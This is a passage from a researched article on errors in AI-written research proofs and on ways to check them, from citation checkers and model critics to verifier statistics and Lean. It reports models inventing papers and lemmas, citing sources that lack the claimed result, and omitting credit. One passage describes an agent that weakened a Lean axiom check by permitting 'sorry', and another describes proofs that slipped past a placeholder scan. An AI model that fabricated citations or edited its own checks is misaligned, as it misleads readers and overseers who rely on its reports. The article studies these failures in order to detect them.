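Their categories differ slightly from the four kinds of fault described here. They give invented citations a separate category and count misapplied theorems as smuggled premises. They classify the "standard Howe-vector existence result" in Nelson's question as a fabricated citation, but it could equally be an unsupported premise, since the boundaries between categories are not sharp.

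To test the tools, the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash three times on each of three February questions: Hairer's, Nelson's and one by Andrew Blumberg on algebraic topology. A usage limit stopped one run, and the other eight produced proofs that were all wrong or incomplete. The first tool extracted 22 citations, matched 16 to entries on a preprint server and left six unresolved. The audit did not confirm that any citation was invented, but a manual reading showed that every proof depended on at least one claim without adequate support.

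The premise detector first picks out sentences with phrases such as "well-known", "clearly" or "fundamental result". A small model then checks each sentence, along with some of the surrounding text, for an important claim with no proof or source. The detector reported five such claims, and the manual reading confirmed them all. They came from four of the eight proofs. The detector missed the other four proofs, which contained no such phrase. Two of these applied results about one class of objects to a broader class, one left out Nelson's twist, and one used an ordinary algebraic formula on Hairer's fields, where it needs correction terms. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee estimate that also checking the conditions of each named theorem would have caught three of these four.

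These results show that unsupported premises can occur without false citations, but they do not measure how common either is. The sample was only eight proofs from one model, which was already well behind the best, and one person judged them all. The researchers picked the three questions because First Proof's comments had already linked them to these two faults. All five of the detector's flags were right, but since none of the proofs was correct, this doesn't show how often it would wrongly flag a correct proof.

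Stronger models may also fail differently. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suspect that models with wider knowledge will more often misapply real theorems, the error their method cannot detect. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's error in Problem 5 fits this prediction, but its solution to Problem 3 still relied on lemmas that were not in its sources.

### Gaps in human proofs

Human authors leave steps out too. Hairer and Peroni describe two lemmas in their proof as "essentially standard" and do not derive them in full, but for each one they cite particular sections of published papers. Where a paper's approximation differs slightly from theirs, they mention the difference and say that it is unimportant, so a specialist who doubts this knows what to check.

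Hairer and Peroni also describe a tempting argument that reaches the correct answer but is not a proof. It treats the measures as though they had ordinary densities and concludes that they are mutually singular because a term in the ratio of the densities becomes infinite. They object that one of the random quantities in the argument does not exist in three dimensions, and that measures can converge even when the logarithms of their densities do not, for which they give a simple example. A model that presented the same calculation as a proof would have reached the right answer by an invalid argument.

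Mathematicians also try to prove false statements. Sucharit Sarkar and his colleagues had shown that certain spaces have one topological property and hoped to prove that they have a stronger one. Problem 7 came from this work. After two or three hours without success, they looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. They never put their mistaken belief in a paper, because failing to prove it led them to question it.

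Written human work has faults too. Abouzaid and colleagues had some of the human solutions for the June round revised after independent experts had checked them. The conjectures in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* came from human papers, and some apparently lacked a condition that their authors had taken for granted.

These examples don't give a human error rate to compare with the models' rates. First Proof accepted only problems that their contributors had already solved, and its referees did not grade human and AI proofs together in a blind review. But the examples do show a difference in how far the word "standard" can be trusted. Hairer and Peroni use it in their proof for steps that other mathematicians have published, with directions for finding them, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used it in its solution to Problem 8 for the one step that the referees most needed to see.

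## False, missing and unsupportive citations

A citation lets an author use a result without proving it again, and shows readers where to find the proof. It does neither if the source does not exist or does not contain the result. Citations in AI-written proofs go wrong in four main ways.

| Fault | What a reader finds | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | No such paper or book | The step has no support |
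| Unsupportive citation | A real source without the stated result | The step has no support, but looks as though it does |
| Misattribution | A real result that comes from somewhere else | The proof stands once someone corrects the reference |
| Missing credit | No reference to work that the proof draws on | The proof stands, but readers cannot tell which parts are new |

Unsupportive citations undermine an argument as much as invented sources do, but they are more dangerous because a reader who searches for the source will find it and may not suspect a problem. On Larry Guth's June problem, in metric geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a "Quoted Theorem" essentially equivalent to the problem, attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the answer in a few easy steps. The paper exists, but Abouzaid and colleagues report that it contains no such statement.

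All three referees noticed the error, helped by knowing that the problem was unpublished and that its contributor had written the cited paper. A mathematician who asks a model about a lemma in an unfamiliar field has no such knowledge and might welcome the claim that the result is already known.

Some unsupportive citations come close to supporting the claim. In Problem 8, one of the works that ProofCouncil cited for its missing fact proves only a special case of that fact. A reader who checks the paper will find a similar theorem and has to notice that it covers less than the proof needs.

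### Invented lemmas in algebraic topology

Andrew Blumberg's February question was about the *slice filtration*, a way of sorting certain objects with built-in symmetries into layers. He asked for a version suited to a more restricted setting and a test for where an object falls in it. A published paper by Hill and Yarnall handles an easier version of the problem, and both the human proof and the AI attempts follow its outline.

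In his comments in Abouzaid and colleagues, Blumberg credits the best answers from Gemini and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro with an essentially correct definition and test, though the proofs were sketchy or garbled in places. But several runs cited nonexistent lemmas by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, leading researchers on the slice filtration, and one run invented an entire paper and attributed the result to it. In Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026), Blumberg put the number of such runs higher, saying that "a bunch of them hallucinated whole papers, and cited them". He added that the same answers from a graduate student would have seemed a good start.

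A source can also contain the right statement without supporting it. Martin Hairer had posted a note on his homepage with a very short sketch of a proof for his question. ChatGPT cited the note as though it contained a detailed proof. The prompt had asked for the standards of the mathematical literature, which do not allow an author to rely on such a sketch.

The causes of these errors can only be inferred, but the way models write makes all four faults likely. The names Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel appear in many papers on the slice filtration, so a model learns to produce them in that context. Far fewer texts repeat the content of a particular lemma, so the model can attach real names to a made-up lemma. If it also predicts a title, journal and year that fit together but match no real paper, it has invented a source.

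Models can misattribute theorems because textbooks and later papers restate theorems that other people proved. In Problem 7, UCLA's harness cited Allen Hatcher's topology textbook in a way that implied a standard theorem was Hatcher's own. A model may also reproduce an argument without crediting its inventor, because training does not label each argument with its source.

Web search reduces these problems but does not remove them. A title and abstract show what a paper is about, but usually not the exact conditions of its lemmas. A search can also miss a paper that uses different terms, and a harness can lose a reference between the model call that finds a paper and the one that writes the proof. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest that stronger models invent a specific result when no real one fits, while weaker ones use vague phrases such as "fundamental result". They acknowledge that their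 sample is too small to settle this.

### Richard Schwartz's missing name

The three systems that solved June's Problem 2 all reworked Schwartz's published argument about paper Möbius bands. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line. It reused his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H without citing him. UCLA's harness used the same labels and cited two older authors on the subject, but not Schwartz. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, called the omission "pretty shocking". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper only as background for the second half of its proof, although the first half follows it closely.

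ChatGPT's solution also wrongly credited a smooth version of the band to Michael Sadowsky, whose construction is not smooth enough. Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver published the first smooth version in 1977. The referees did not lower the grade for this, because an author could easily correct the reference.

Abouzaid and colleagues thought that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's text immediately if a person had submitted it. It passed under First Proof's rules because the mathematics was correct. But the missing citation also makes it harder to tell what the system achieved. Much of the first half of the solution is adapted from Schwartz's paper, while the second half contains a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees. Schwartz had written before the test that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed", and a reader who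 did not know his paper could have mistaken the adapted half for such a solution.

A system that overlooks earlier work can prove less than it otherwise would, as well as fail to give credit. On Problem 3, ProofCouncil reduced the question to a criterion that is essentially a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, but did not recognise it. If it had, it could have found Alexey Pokrovskiy's published partial result and covered every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, as the human proof does.

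### How many solutions had faulty references

For each June solution, the referees recorded whether it lacked a needed reference, contained an incorrect one, or both. "Incorrect" covers references that were invented, wrong or unsupportive. The counts below include the theorem that ChatGPT attributed to Guth.

| System | Missing only | Incorrect only | Both | None flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
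| UCLA Moonshot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Momus | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

At least 24 of the 39 solutions (62%) had a problem with references. Solutions that passed had such problems about as often as those that failed, but the kinds of problem differed. Ten of the 22 failed solutions had incorrect references, compared with only three of the 17 that passed. Eight of the passing solutions had missing references but no incorrect ones, compared with three of the failed solutions. This fits the differences among the four faults, since a proof can be correct without crediting a source but often fails without a lemma it needs. The incorrect references didn't necessarily cause the failures, because a model that cannot prove a step may cite something to cover the gap.

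ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had incorrect references in seven solutions, more than the other three systems combined. It was prompted to give "either complete proofs or careful citations" for every intermediate statement, so when it could not prove a statement, it could comply only by citing a source. The two harnesses built mainly on the same model each had incorrect references in two solutions. Their citation checks may have helped, but the harnesses also used different prompts and far more computation. Momus had few references flagged, partly because it cited so little. Its solution to Problem 9 had no bibliography, and its only reference was to the wrong paper.

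According to First Proof, the leading models cited the literature substantially better by October, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's had adequate citations. GPT-6 Astra got seven proofs right, so at least three of its correct proofs had inadequate citations. By the same calculation, at least two of ProofCouncil's correct proofs did too. These totals aren't directly comparable with June's, and they don't separate missing credit from references that fail to support a step.

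### A checker that opens the source

In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source harness they built around the failures they had seen in research-level proofs. They found that, without a dedicated citation checker, "a high percentage" of the citations from strong models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were faulty, though they give no figure. The faults included made-up theorem statements, wrong attributions, dead links, and real sources that did not contain the claim.

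QED requires citations to be written in a form that is easier to check. For each result it cites, the model writing the proof must give the exact statement, the source's title and authors, the result's location, and an explanation of why its conditions hold. A separate model call then checks each citation in five steps. If every step worked perfectly, the check would catch the errors described above at different steps.

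1. The web address leads to the source. Blumberg's invented paper would probably fail here.
2. The title and authors match. In one of Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's proofs, a bibliography entry with the wrong initials for Ravenel would fail.
3. The exact statement appears at the cited location. The theorem attributed to Guth would fail.
4. The proof quotes the statement word for word. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5 would fail, because it changed "almost everywhere" to "everywhere".
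5. The proof applies the result correctly, with all its conditions satisfied. Momus's use of Schwartz's theorem for maps that stretch the paper would fail.

QED also requires an outline of the argument that lists the conditions of every cited theorem as separate goals. Line-by-line checking starts only after the citations and the outline pass.

The first two steps are clerical, and ordinary software can do much of the work. The third and fourth require the full text of the source, which a model may not be able to get for an old book or a paper behind a paywall. The fifth is mathematical and can be as hard as any other step in the proof.

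An and colleagues tested these parts of QED on two probability problems by removing them. Without the required format, the model misstated a theorem in some attempts and then applied it invalidly. In others it applied the theorem correctly but explained too little for an expert to follow easily. Without the checker, a key step in one attempt relied on a theorem found only in unpublished research notes. These results show that the checks can catch real faults, but two problems are too few to estimate what share they catch.

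Weaker checks can pass faulty citations. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's tool accepted a citation if any author's surname appeared in one of the top three search results, or if at least half of the words in the title matched. It passed the entry with Ravenel's wrong initials, and it could also pass an invented lemma attributed to any real paper, because it did not check the paper's contents. They intended the tool only to flag suspicious references for a person to examine.

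### Claims that cite nothing

A common proposal for reducing invented references is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. A model given passages from the papers by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel should be less likely to make up lemmas and attribute them to those papers.

Neither retrieval nor citation checking deals with a claim that has no citation. A citation checker works through a list of references, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave none for its false premise about Hairer's measure. Retrieval might have put a paper with the correct statement in the prompt, but the model could still have written the false premise.

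To catch such claims, a checker has to start from the argument instead of the bibliography and require a proof or a source for every step that needs one. QED's outline attempts this, but it still depends on a model to identify which steps are routine, and the model may let a claim through if it misclassifies it as well known.

A missing citation also leaves no bibliography entry to check, so a reader has to search for the idea itself, which is easier for someone who knows the field. Tamara Kolda, who contributed the tenth February question, received a correct AI solution that was more efficient than her own and contained an insight she had missed. Because she knew that models often reproduce existing work, she searched for the technique by name and found the main idea in an earlier paper that the solution did not cite. She plans to use parts of the solution, with better attribution.

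### Known results announced as new

Kolda's search prevented the mistake, made in several announcements, of presenting published solutions as new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, replied that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published, and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5's search was still useful because it corrected Bloom's database.

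Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum of novelty that Terence Tao set out in his 2026 lecture. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it combines known results and techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. It can be hard to judge where a solution falls on this spectrum, particularly if its references are incomplete.

OpenAI released ten mathematical results on 1 August 2026, originally describing the problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (Willison, 2026). Experts objected to two of the ten, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One was a new bound on how densely balls can fill space in high dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper of his, and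 that OpenAI's paper had presented the argument as its own. He called the pattern systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct.

The other result showed that some groups are not *sofic*, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a certain way. Its key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper. He objected to the publicity, because the two earlier papers showed that people had been making progress. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

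OpenAI replied, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results", and said it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. It planned small updates to the paper and changed the wording of the announcement. In the revised text, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says that each result resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing problem. It also argues against claiming human authorship for a proof that an AI system generated, which is a separate question from crediting the mathematicians whose ideas the proof uses.

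Neither complaint was about correctness. It is also unclear how far the model was to blame, because people prepared the manuscripts with its help and may have added the references themselves. Fournier-Facio's objection to the publicity is only about the company.

In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reported questions about whether outside mathematicians' unpublished research deserved credit for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A citation checker cannot settle such a dispute because it can compare the proof only with published work.

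## Why models miss errors when they check proofs

A proof checker has to follow the argument, whereas a citation checker can compare a claim with its source. Most systems that write research proofs use a language model to check them, often the same one that wrote the proof.

### The author and the critic

The usual design is a loop in which one model call writes a proof, another lists its faults, and a third revises the proof to remove them. The loop continues until the checker finds no faults or until time or money runs out.

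*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop behind its system's entry in June's First Proof round. An author, GPT-5.5 Pro, keeps three files: the proof, its bibliography, and notes on ideas and failed attempts. In each round, the author revises these files. It can send questions to three models from different companies, which answer without seeing one another's replies, and can have a separate agent run calculations in mathematical software. A critic, also GPT-5.5 Pro, then reads the files and reports gaps and errors.

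The critic keeps a record of earlier rounds so it can check whether the author has fixed the faults it raised. That record can also bias the critic, so ProofCouncil starts a new critic every three rounds. When a critic accepts a proof, another critic that has seen none of the discussion also reads it. The system returns the proof as a solution only if both critics accept it and the author has marked it as ready.

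This second reading mattered most on Problem 10, in von Neumann algebras. The critic with a record accepted the proof in seven rounds, and the fresh critic rejected it every time. The referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete. But on Problem 8 the critics accepted a proof that the referees rejected, and on Problem 3 they rejected every version of a proof that the referees passed.

Schmitt and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5 Pro the failed solution to Problem 8 again. Given only the solution, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. When it also had the human proof for comparison, it recommended major revisions, and after reading the referees' reports it agreed that the central claim was unproved. The model recognised how serious the gap was only with help that a checker of new research doesn't have.

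A critic model can also misread the question in the same way as the model that wrote the proof. Schmitt and colleagues ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems that mathematicians had sent them, and received comments on 21 of the results. The mathematicians judged five solutions complete and another two promising, and none reported a false proof among the outputs that claimed a solution. But two outputs correctly solved an easier problem than the one the mathematician had meant. QED, the harness from An and colleagues, compares the problem statement in the proof with the original word by word. This would catch a changed condition, but probably not a condition that the writer and critic models both misunderstand.

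### What a pass is worth

Suppose 20 of 100 proofs are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of incorrect ones. It accepts 18 correct proofs and 16 incorrect ones, so 18 of the 34 accepted proofs, or 53%, are correct.

Now suppose a proof must pass three checks. If the verdicts are independent, a correct proof passes all three with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and a wrong one with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. About 96% of the proofs that pass are then correct. If the verdicts are fully correlated, the second and third always repeat the first, and the figure stays at 53%.

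Real verdicts usually fall in between. Suppose that eight of the 80 wrong proofs contain an error that the verifier never detects, and that each of the other 72 has a one-in-nine chance of passing on each check. A single check still lets through 16 wrong proofs on average. Three checks remove almost all of the 72 but none of the eight.

| Rule | Right proofs passed, of 20 | Wrong proofs passed, of 80 | Share of passed proofs that are right |
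|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 18 | 16 | 53% |
| Three passes, independent | 14.6 | 0.6 | 96% |
| Three passes, eight errors never noticed | 14.6 | 8.1 | 64% |
| Three passes, fully correlated | 18 | 16 | 53% |

In the case with eight unnoticed errors, a fourth check would make the results slightly worse, because it would remove more correct proofs and none of the eight wrong ones.

The value of a pass also depends on how hard the problems are. If only five of the 100 proofs are right, the same verifier passes 4.5 right proofs and 19 wrong ones on average, so a proof that passes once is right only 19% of the time. A verifier that works well on exercises can therefore be unreliable on open problems, even if it spots errors just as well.

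### Many proofs and many verdicts

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, tried to improve checking by repeating it many times with Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from NVIDIA. In their basic design, one version of the model writes 128 proofs of a problem and then judges each up to 64 times. It uses the same scale as the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, on which a complete proof gets 1. The system discards unreadable verdicts and accepts a proof only if at least 60 verdicts remain and all of them are 1. If no proof qualifies, the model revises each of the 32 best-scoring proofs four times, and the process repeats for up to eight rounds.

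The rule has to be strict because the system checks so many proofs. Suppose all 128 proofs are wrong and the checker has a 1% chance of accepting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99^128, or 72%. Accepting a wrong proof is also worse than rejecting a right one, because it ends the search. A rejected proof stays in the pool, where the model can revise it, and the system can still submit it at the end if it has accepted nothing else.

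For the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team used three versions of the model: the general release, one trained further on worked examples, and one trained further by reinforcement learning. Together they wrote 384 proofs of each problem in the first round. The two specially trained versions then gave eight verdicts each, and all 16 had to be full marks. The system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold threshold.

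Moshkov and colleagues also compared acceptance rules on 300 proofs. A jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) decided which proofs were correct, so the resulting rates measure agreement with that jury rather than with people.

| Versions giving verdicts | Full marks required | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
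| Reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Worked examples | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The general release accepted nearly a third of the wrong proofs even though all eight verdicts had to agree. If the verdicts were independent, each would have to pass about 87% of wrong proofs to produce this result. More likely, certain wrong proofs got full marks almost every time. The sample contained many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the rates would probably be lower for a typical batch.

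Verdicts from a different version were more useful if that version was strict. The version trained on worked examples accepted eight wrong proofs on its own. Adding eight verdicts from the reinforcement-learning version caught six of them, while adding eight from the general release caught only two. One badly wrong proof received full marks in all 24 verdicts from the three versions, so every combination accepted it. The proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refutes its answer.

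Variety also helped in writing proofs. On 30 problems, doubling the reinforcement-learning version's attempts from 128 to 256 raised the jury's score from 135 to 139 out of 210. Using about the same computation instead for 64 attempts from the version trained on worked examples raised it to 159.

### Why models share errors

A model that has learned a theorem without one of its conditions can make the same mistake when checking a proof as when writing one. Starting a fresh conversation removes the record of the earlier attempt but doesn't change the model's parameters. Versions that a company builds from one pretrained model share most of what they learned and are often trained with similar rewards. Models from different companies differ more, but they also learn from much of the same mathematical literature.

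Direct evidence on shared errors is limited. An and colleagues initially used the same model, in separate calls, to write and check proofs. They report that the checker often missed subtle flaws, but give no figures. At the 2026 olympiad, the Nemotron verifiers and a jury of three other companies' models both overestimated the system's total by about two points. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share. If they are right, using another company's model as a checker is not always enough. But two problems are a small sample, and the overestimate was modest.

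However, QED's tests on research problems show that a model can usefully check its own proofs if the procedure is strict enough. GPT-5.5 wrote 214 candidate proofs and also checked them, under instructions that kept the checker from seeing the author's working. It accepted 17, and the experts who had posed the problems agreed that all 17 were correct. With only 17 accepted proofs, the true rate of false acceptances could still be as high as about 16%. An and colleagues also do not report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

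Gonzalez and colleagues also found almost no tendency for models to give higher marks to proofs written by models from their own family. This rules out simple favouritism, at least in their data, but two models can still overlook the same missing condition.

### Comparing model graders with experts

For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez and colleagues had seven models and human experts grade the same set of more than 1,300 university-level proofs. Where possible, two experts worked on each problem and a third settled disagreements. The models received detailed marking guides that experts had revised. A score of at least 0.9 out of 1 counted as a pass.

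The models were mostly too lenient. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed, DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6%, and GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader, passed 38%. They were less likely to fail proofs that the experts had passed, and even DeepSeek-V3, the harshest grader, failed only 12.3% of these. The direction of the error depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were too high by 0.36 on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 too low, probably because they penalised proofs for leaving out routine steps, which experts accept. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking guide barely changed its agreement with the experts.

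These figures imply that GPT-5.2 Pro passed about 91% of the good proofs, and that about 83% of the proofs it passed were good. The second figure is high partly because the experts had passed two thirds of the proofs. If only 20% of the proofs were good, only about 38% of those the same grader passed would be good.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, such as logical gaps and misapplied theorems. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers then measured how well the grades given by 20 models agreed with the experts' grades, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Large differences in grades lowered the score more than small ones.

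Agreement between the two experts was 0.76. Models given a correct solution and a marking scheme stayed below 0.70. Without these aids, the best model reached only 0.53. Taking the most common of 16 grades helped only a little, partly because the settings made each model give nearly the same answer every time.

Most models gave too many points when they had the marking scheme, and many gave too few when they didn't. GPT-5 was about one point too generous with the scheme and half a point too harsh without it, and Kimi K2.5 went from two points too generous to one point too harsh. Gemini 3 Pro was too generous in both cases. A harsh grader can take points off a sound step and still miss the planted error.

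Some models graded proofs better when Ospanov and colleagues had them argue for each possible grade and then judge which argument was fairest. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63. But the method needs a correct solution and a marking scheme, which don't exist for a new theorem.

Research proofs are therefore closer to the harder version of the olympiad test, and the staged experiment on ProofCouncil's Problem 8 suggests that the missing reference matters for them too. Agreement probably drops for research proofs too, but neither study shows whether graders will be too lenient or too harsh, and ProofCouncil's critics made both mistakes in one round. The exact percentages are even less likely to apply to research, because the graders in both studies are older than GPT-6 Astra and errors that people plant may be easier or harder to find than a model's own.

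### When a crash counts as a rejection

Checking can also fail because of the software around the models. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) recorded every model call in three long runs on an open problem in coding theory. The problem is to find what fraction of a two-way exchange an adversary can erase before a message can no longer get through. Mathematicians know that the limit is between 3/5 and 2/3. A different model wrote the proofs in each run. Together, the runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694.

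GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed every attempt presented as a complete proof, and all three had to approve it. The software recorded any technical error as "not approved", so that no unchecked proof could pass. Claude's review failed in ten of the twelve attempts that reached this stage, because the software could not read its output or the connection returned an error. Those ten attempts could not have passed even if the proofs were correct. The runs looked normal to the operators because the software stored the same result for a technical error as for a mathematical rejection.

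The three-model rule prevented some false, or at least premature, announcements. Gemini approved three attempts that claimed the answer was exactly 2/3, and wrote that one of them "elegantly resolves the open problem". GPT rejected all three. Gemini had written ten of the 12 attempts, so at least one of the three it approved was its own. No expert examined the three attempts, and Xu and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether a different model was needed or whether a second check by Gemini would have been enough.

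The system also kept a library of lemmas for later attempts. A model extracted statements with proofs from every attempt and every review. Reviews often contain false statements that are derived only to refute a claim. A reviewer refuting the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime might write, "By the lemma, 1,681 is prime, but 1,681 is 41 × 41." If the software stores only "1,681 is prime", the library gains a false lemma.

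Of the 93 lemmas that the system added, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts. One was a reviewer's arithmetic correction, "p = 4/9, not 5/8", which the library stored as a separate result. The arithmetic is right, but a model that retrieves the entry could mistake it for an established fact about the open problem. The runs shared the library, and the model that searched it cited at least one of these 24 lemmas in 11.8% of its answers. Most of those answers went to the GPT run, which had produced no reviews.

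Xu and colleagues stress that the figure of 24 out of 93 describes where the lemmas came from, not how many were false, and they did not show that any of them damaged a later proof. The other 69 also came from attempts that no panel had approved. The extraction step did filter out some bad material, taking an average of 0.25 lemmas from attempts that a test prompt had told the model to fabricate, compared with 3.82 from genuine ones. The researchers suggest labelling each stored statement with its origin and recording a failed check separately from a rejection. Both changes take little work, and users of any such system can ask whether it includes them.

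### The price of checking

Despite these failures, repeated rounds of writing and checking proofs improve results. In the Nemotron experiments, the reinforcement-learning version working alone had accepted proofs for seven of 30 problems after one round and 23 after eight. The jury's score for the accepted proofs rose from 47 to 152 out of 210. Some of this gain came from making more attempts, but the later attempts built on earlier proofs and the verifiers' criticisms.

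The gain is smaller and more expensive on research problems. In October, ProofCouncil solved two more of First Proof's problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, at about fifty times the cost, so each extra correct proof cost about $930. The difference could be luck. Even if it was not, it is unclear how much checking contributed, because ProofCouncil also used other models and far more computation.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on who reads the output. In June, 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, or about a day and a half of specialist time per solution. Checking could easily be worthwhile if it spares a specialist from reading even one or two bad proofs. For someone who only wants ideas to try, a single query is the better choice.

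Some of the most dependable checks in ProofCouncil were calculations. Schmitt and colleagues report that the agent with mathematical software found counterexamples to several claims the author had proposed as intermediate steps. A counterexample disproves a claim regardless of the critic's verdict. Few steps in a research proof are simple enough to test this way, and for the rest, a calculation that finds no counterexample is not a proof.

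## What Lean catches and what it leaves to people

The most reliable checks in ProofCouncil were calculations, because their results do not depend on a model's opinion. Lean extends this kind of check to a whole proof. The proof is written as code, and a program tests every step against fixed rules.

### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem and its proof:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop)
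    (f : P → Q) (g : Q → R) (p : P) : R :=
  g (f p)
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces three statements, P, Q and R. The second line lists the assumptions: f is a proof that P implies Q, g is a proof that Q implies R, and p is a proof of P. The claim, R, follows the last colon. The third line is the proof.

Lean treats a proof of "P implies Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. *Can the Library Speak?* (2026) gives the rule that Lean accepts a function applied to an input if the input has the type the function requires. So f p is a proof of Q, and g (f p) is a proof of R, the claim. If the third line were "g p", Lean would reject it, because g requires a proof of Q and p is a proof of P.

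Longer proofs work the same way. A theorem about every whole number is a function that takes a number and returns a proof for that number. The function also takes a proof of each of the theorem's conditions, so anyone who applies the theorem has to supply those proofs. Lean's checks would have stopped several of the faulty proofs in First Proof. The phrase "standard arguments" can't replace a proof, and a theorem about almost every starting point can't be used as a theorem about all of them, because the two have different types.

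Models often write Lean proofs with *tactics*, commands that search for steps automatically. Tactics can have bugs, but their output must pass the *kernel*, the small trusted program that checks proofs against Lean's logical rules. *The State of Lean* (De Moura, 2026) notes that users can also export a proof and check it independently. If a proof compiles without placeholders or added axioms, its formal statement is a theorem, so a reader does not have to trust the model or follow its reasoning.

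### Placeholders and added axioms

Lean users mark unfinished work with the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a proof of anything. Lean will compile a file that falsely states that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n and gives "sorry" as the proof. *SorryDB* (2026), a test built from unfinished Lean projects, therefore requires a model to remove the "sorry" and produce a file that compiles.

The placeholder is an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, including those its lemmas depend on. According to *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026), Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, assumes only three axioms: the axiom of choice and two rules about equality. An author can add an axiom in place of a published result that is too hard to formalize, but Rute (2025) warned in a Lean forum that "every axiom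 makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

Searching the code for "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, does not catch every incomplete proof. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested three small models on 659 Putnam problems written in Lean. One model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, appeared to solve 44 problems when a search method gave it 128 attempts at each. All 44 proofs compiled and passed a scan for "sorry", but a list of the axioms they relied on showed that 19 depended on the placeholder. Those 19 used a tactic that could leave the placeholder behind without the word appearing in the code.

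The search method probably did not cause this, since ordinary sampling with the same number of attempts gave a similar share, 8 of 18. The other two models had no such proofs, and DeepSeek's model had none on three other tests. So the 19 in 44 result shows why the axiom list matters, but it is not a typical rate.

An agent that can edit a proof check can also weaken it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an agent that responded to a failing axiom check by adding "sorry" to the list of permitted axioms. An audit caught the change 14 minutes later.

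*Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) reports that the axiom list can miss axioms that enter through certain imported definitions. A tool called comparator is stricter. A person first states the theorem in a separate file that uses only Mathlib. According to a package page on Reservoir, comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement from the standard axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again.

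The kernel can have bugs too. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It contained no placeholder but exploited a kernel bug that made it possible to prove anything. The Lean developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report on 28 July, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

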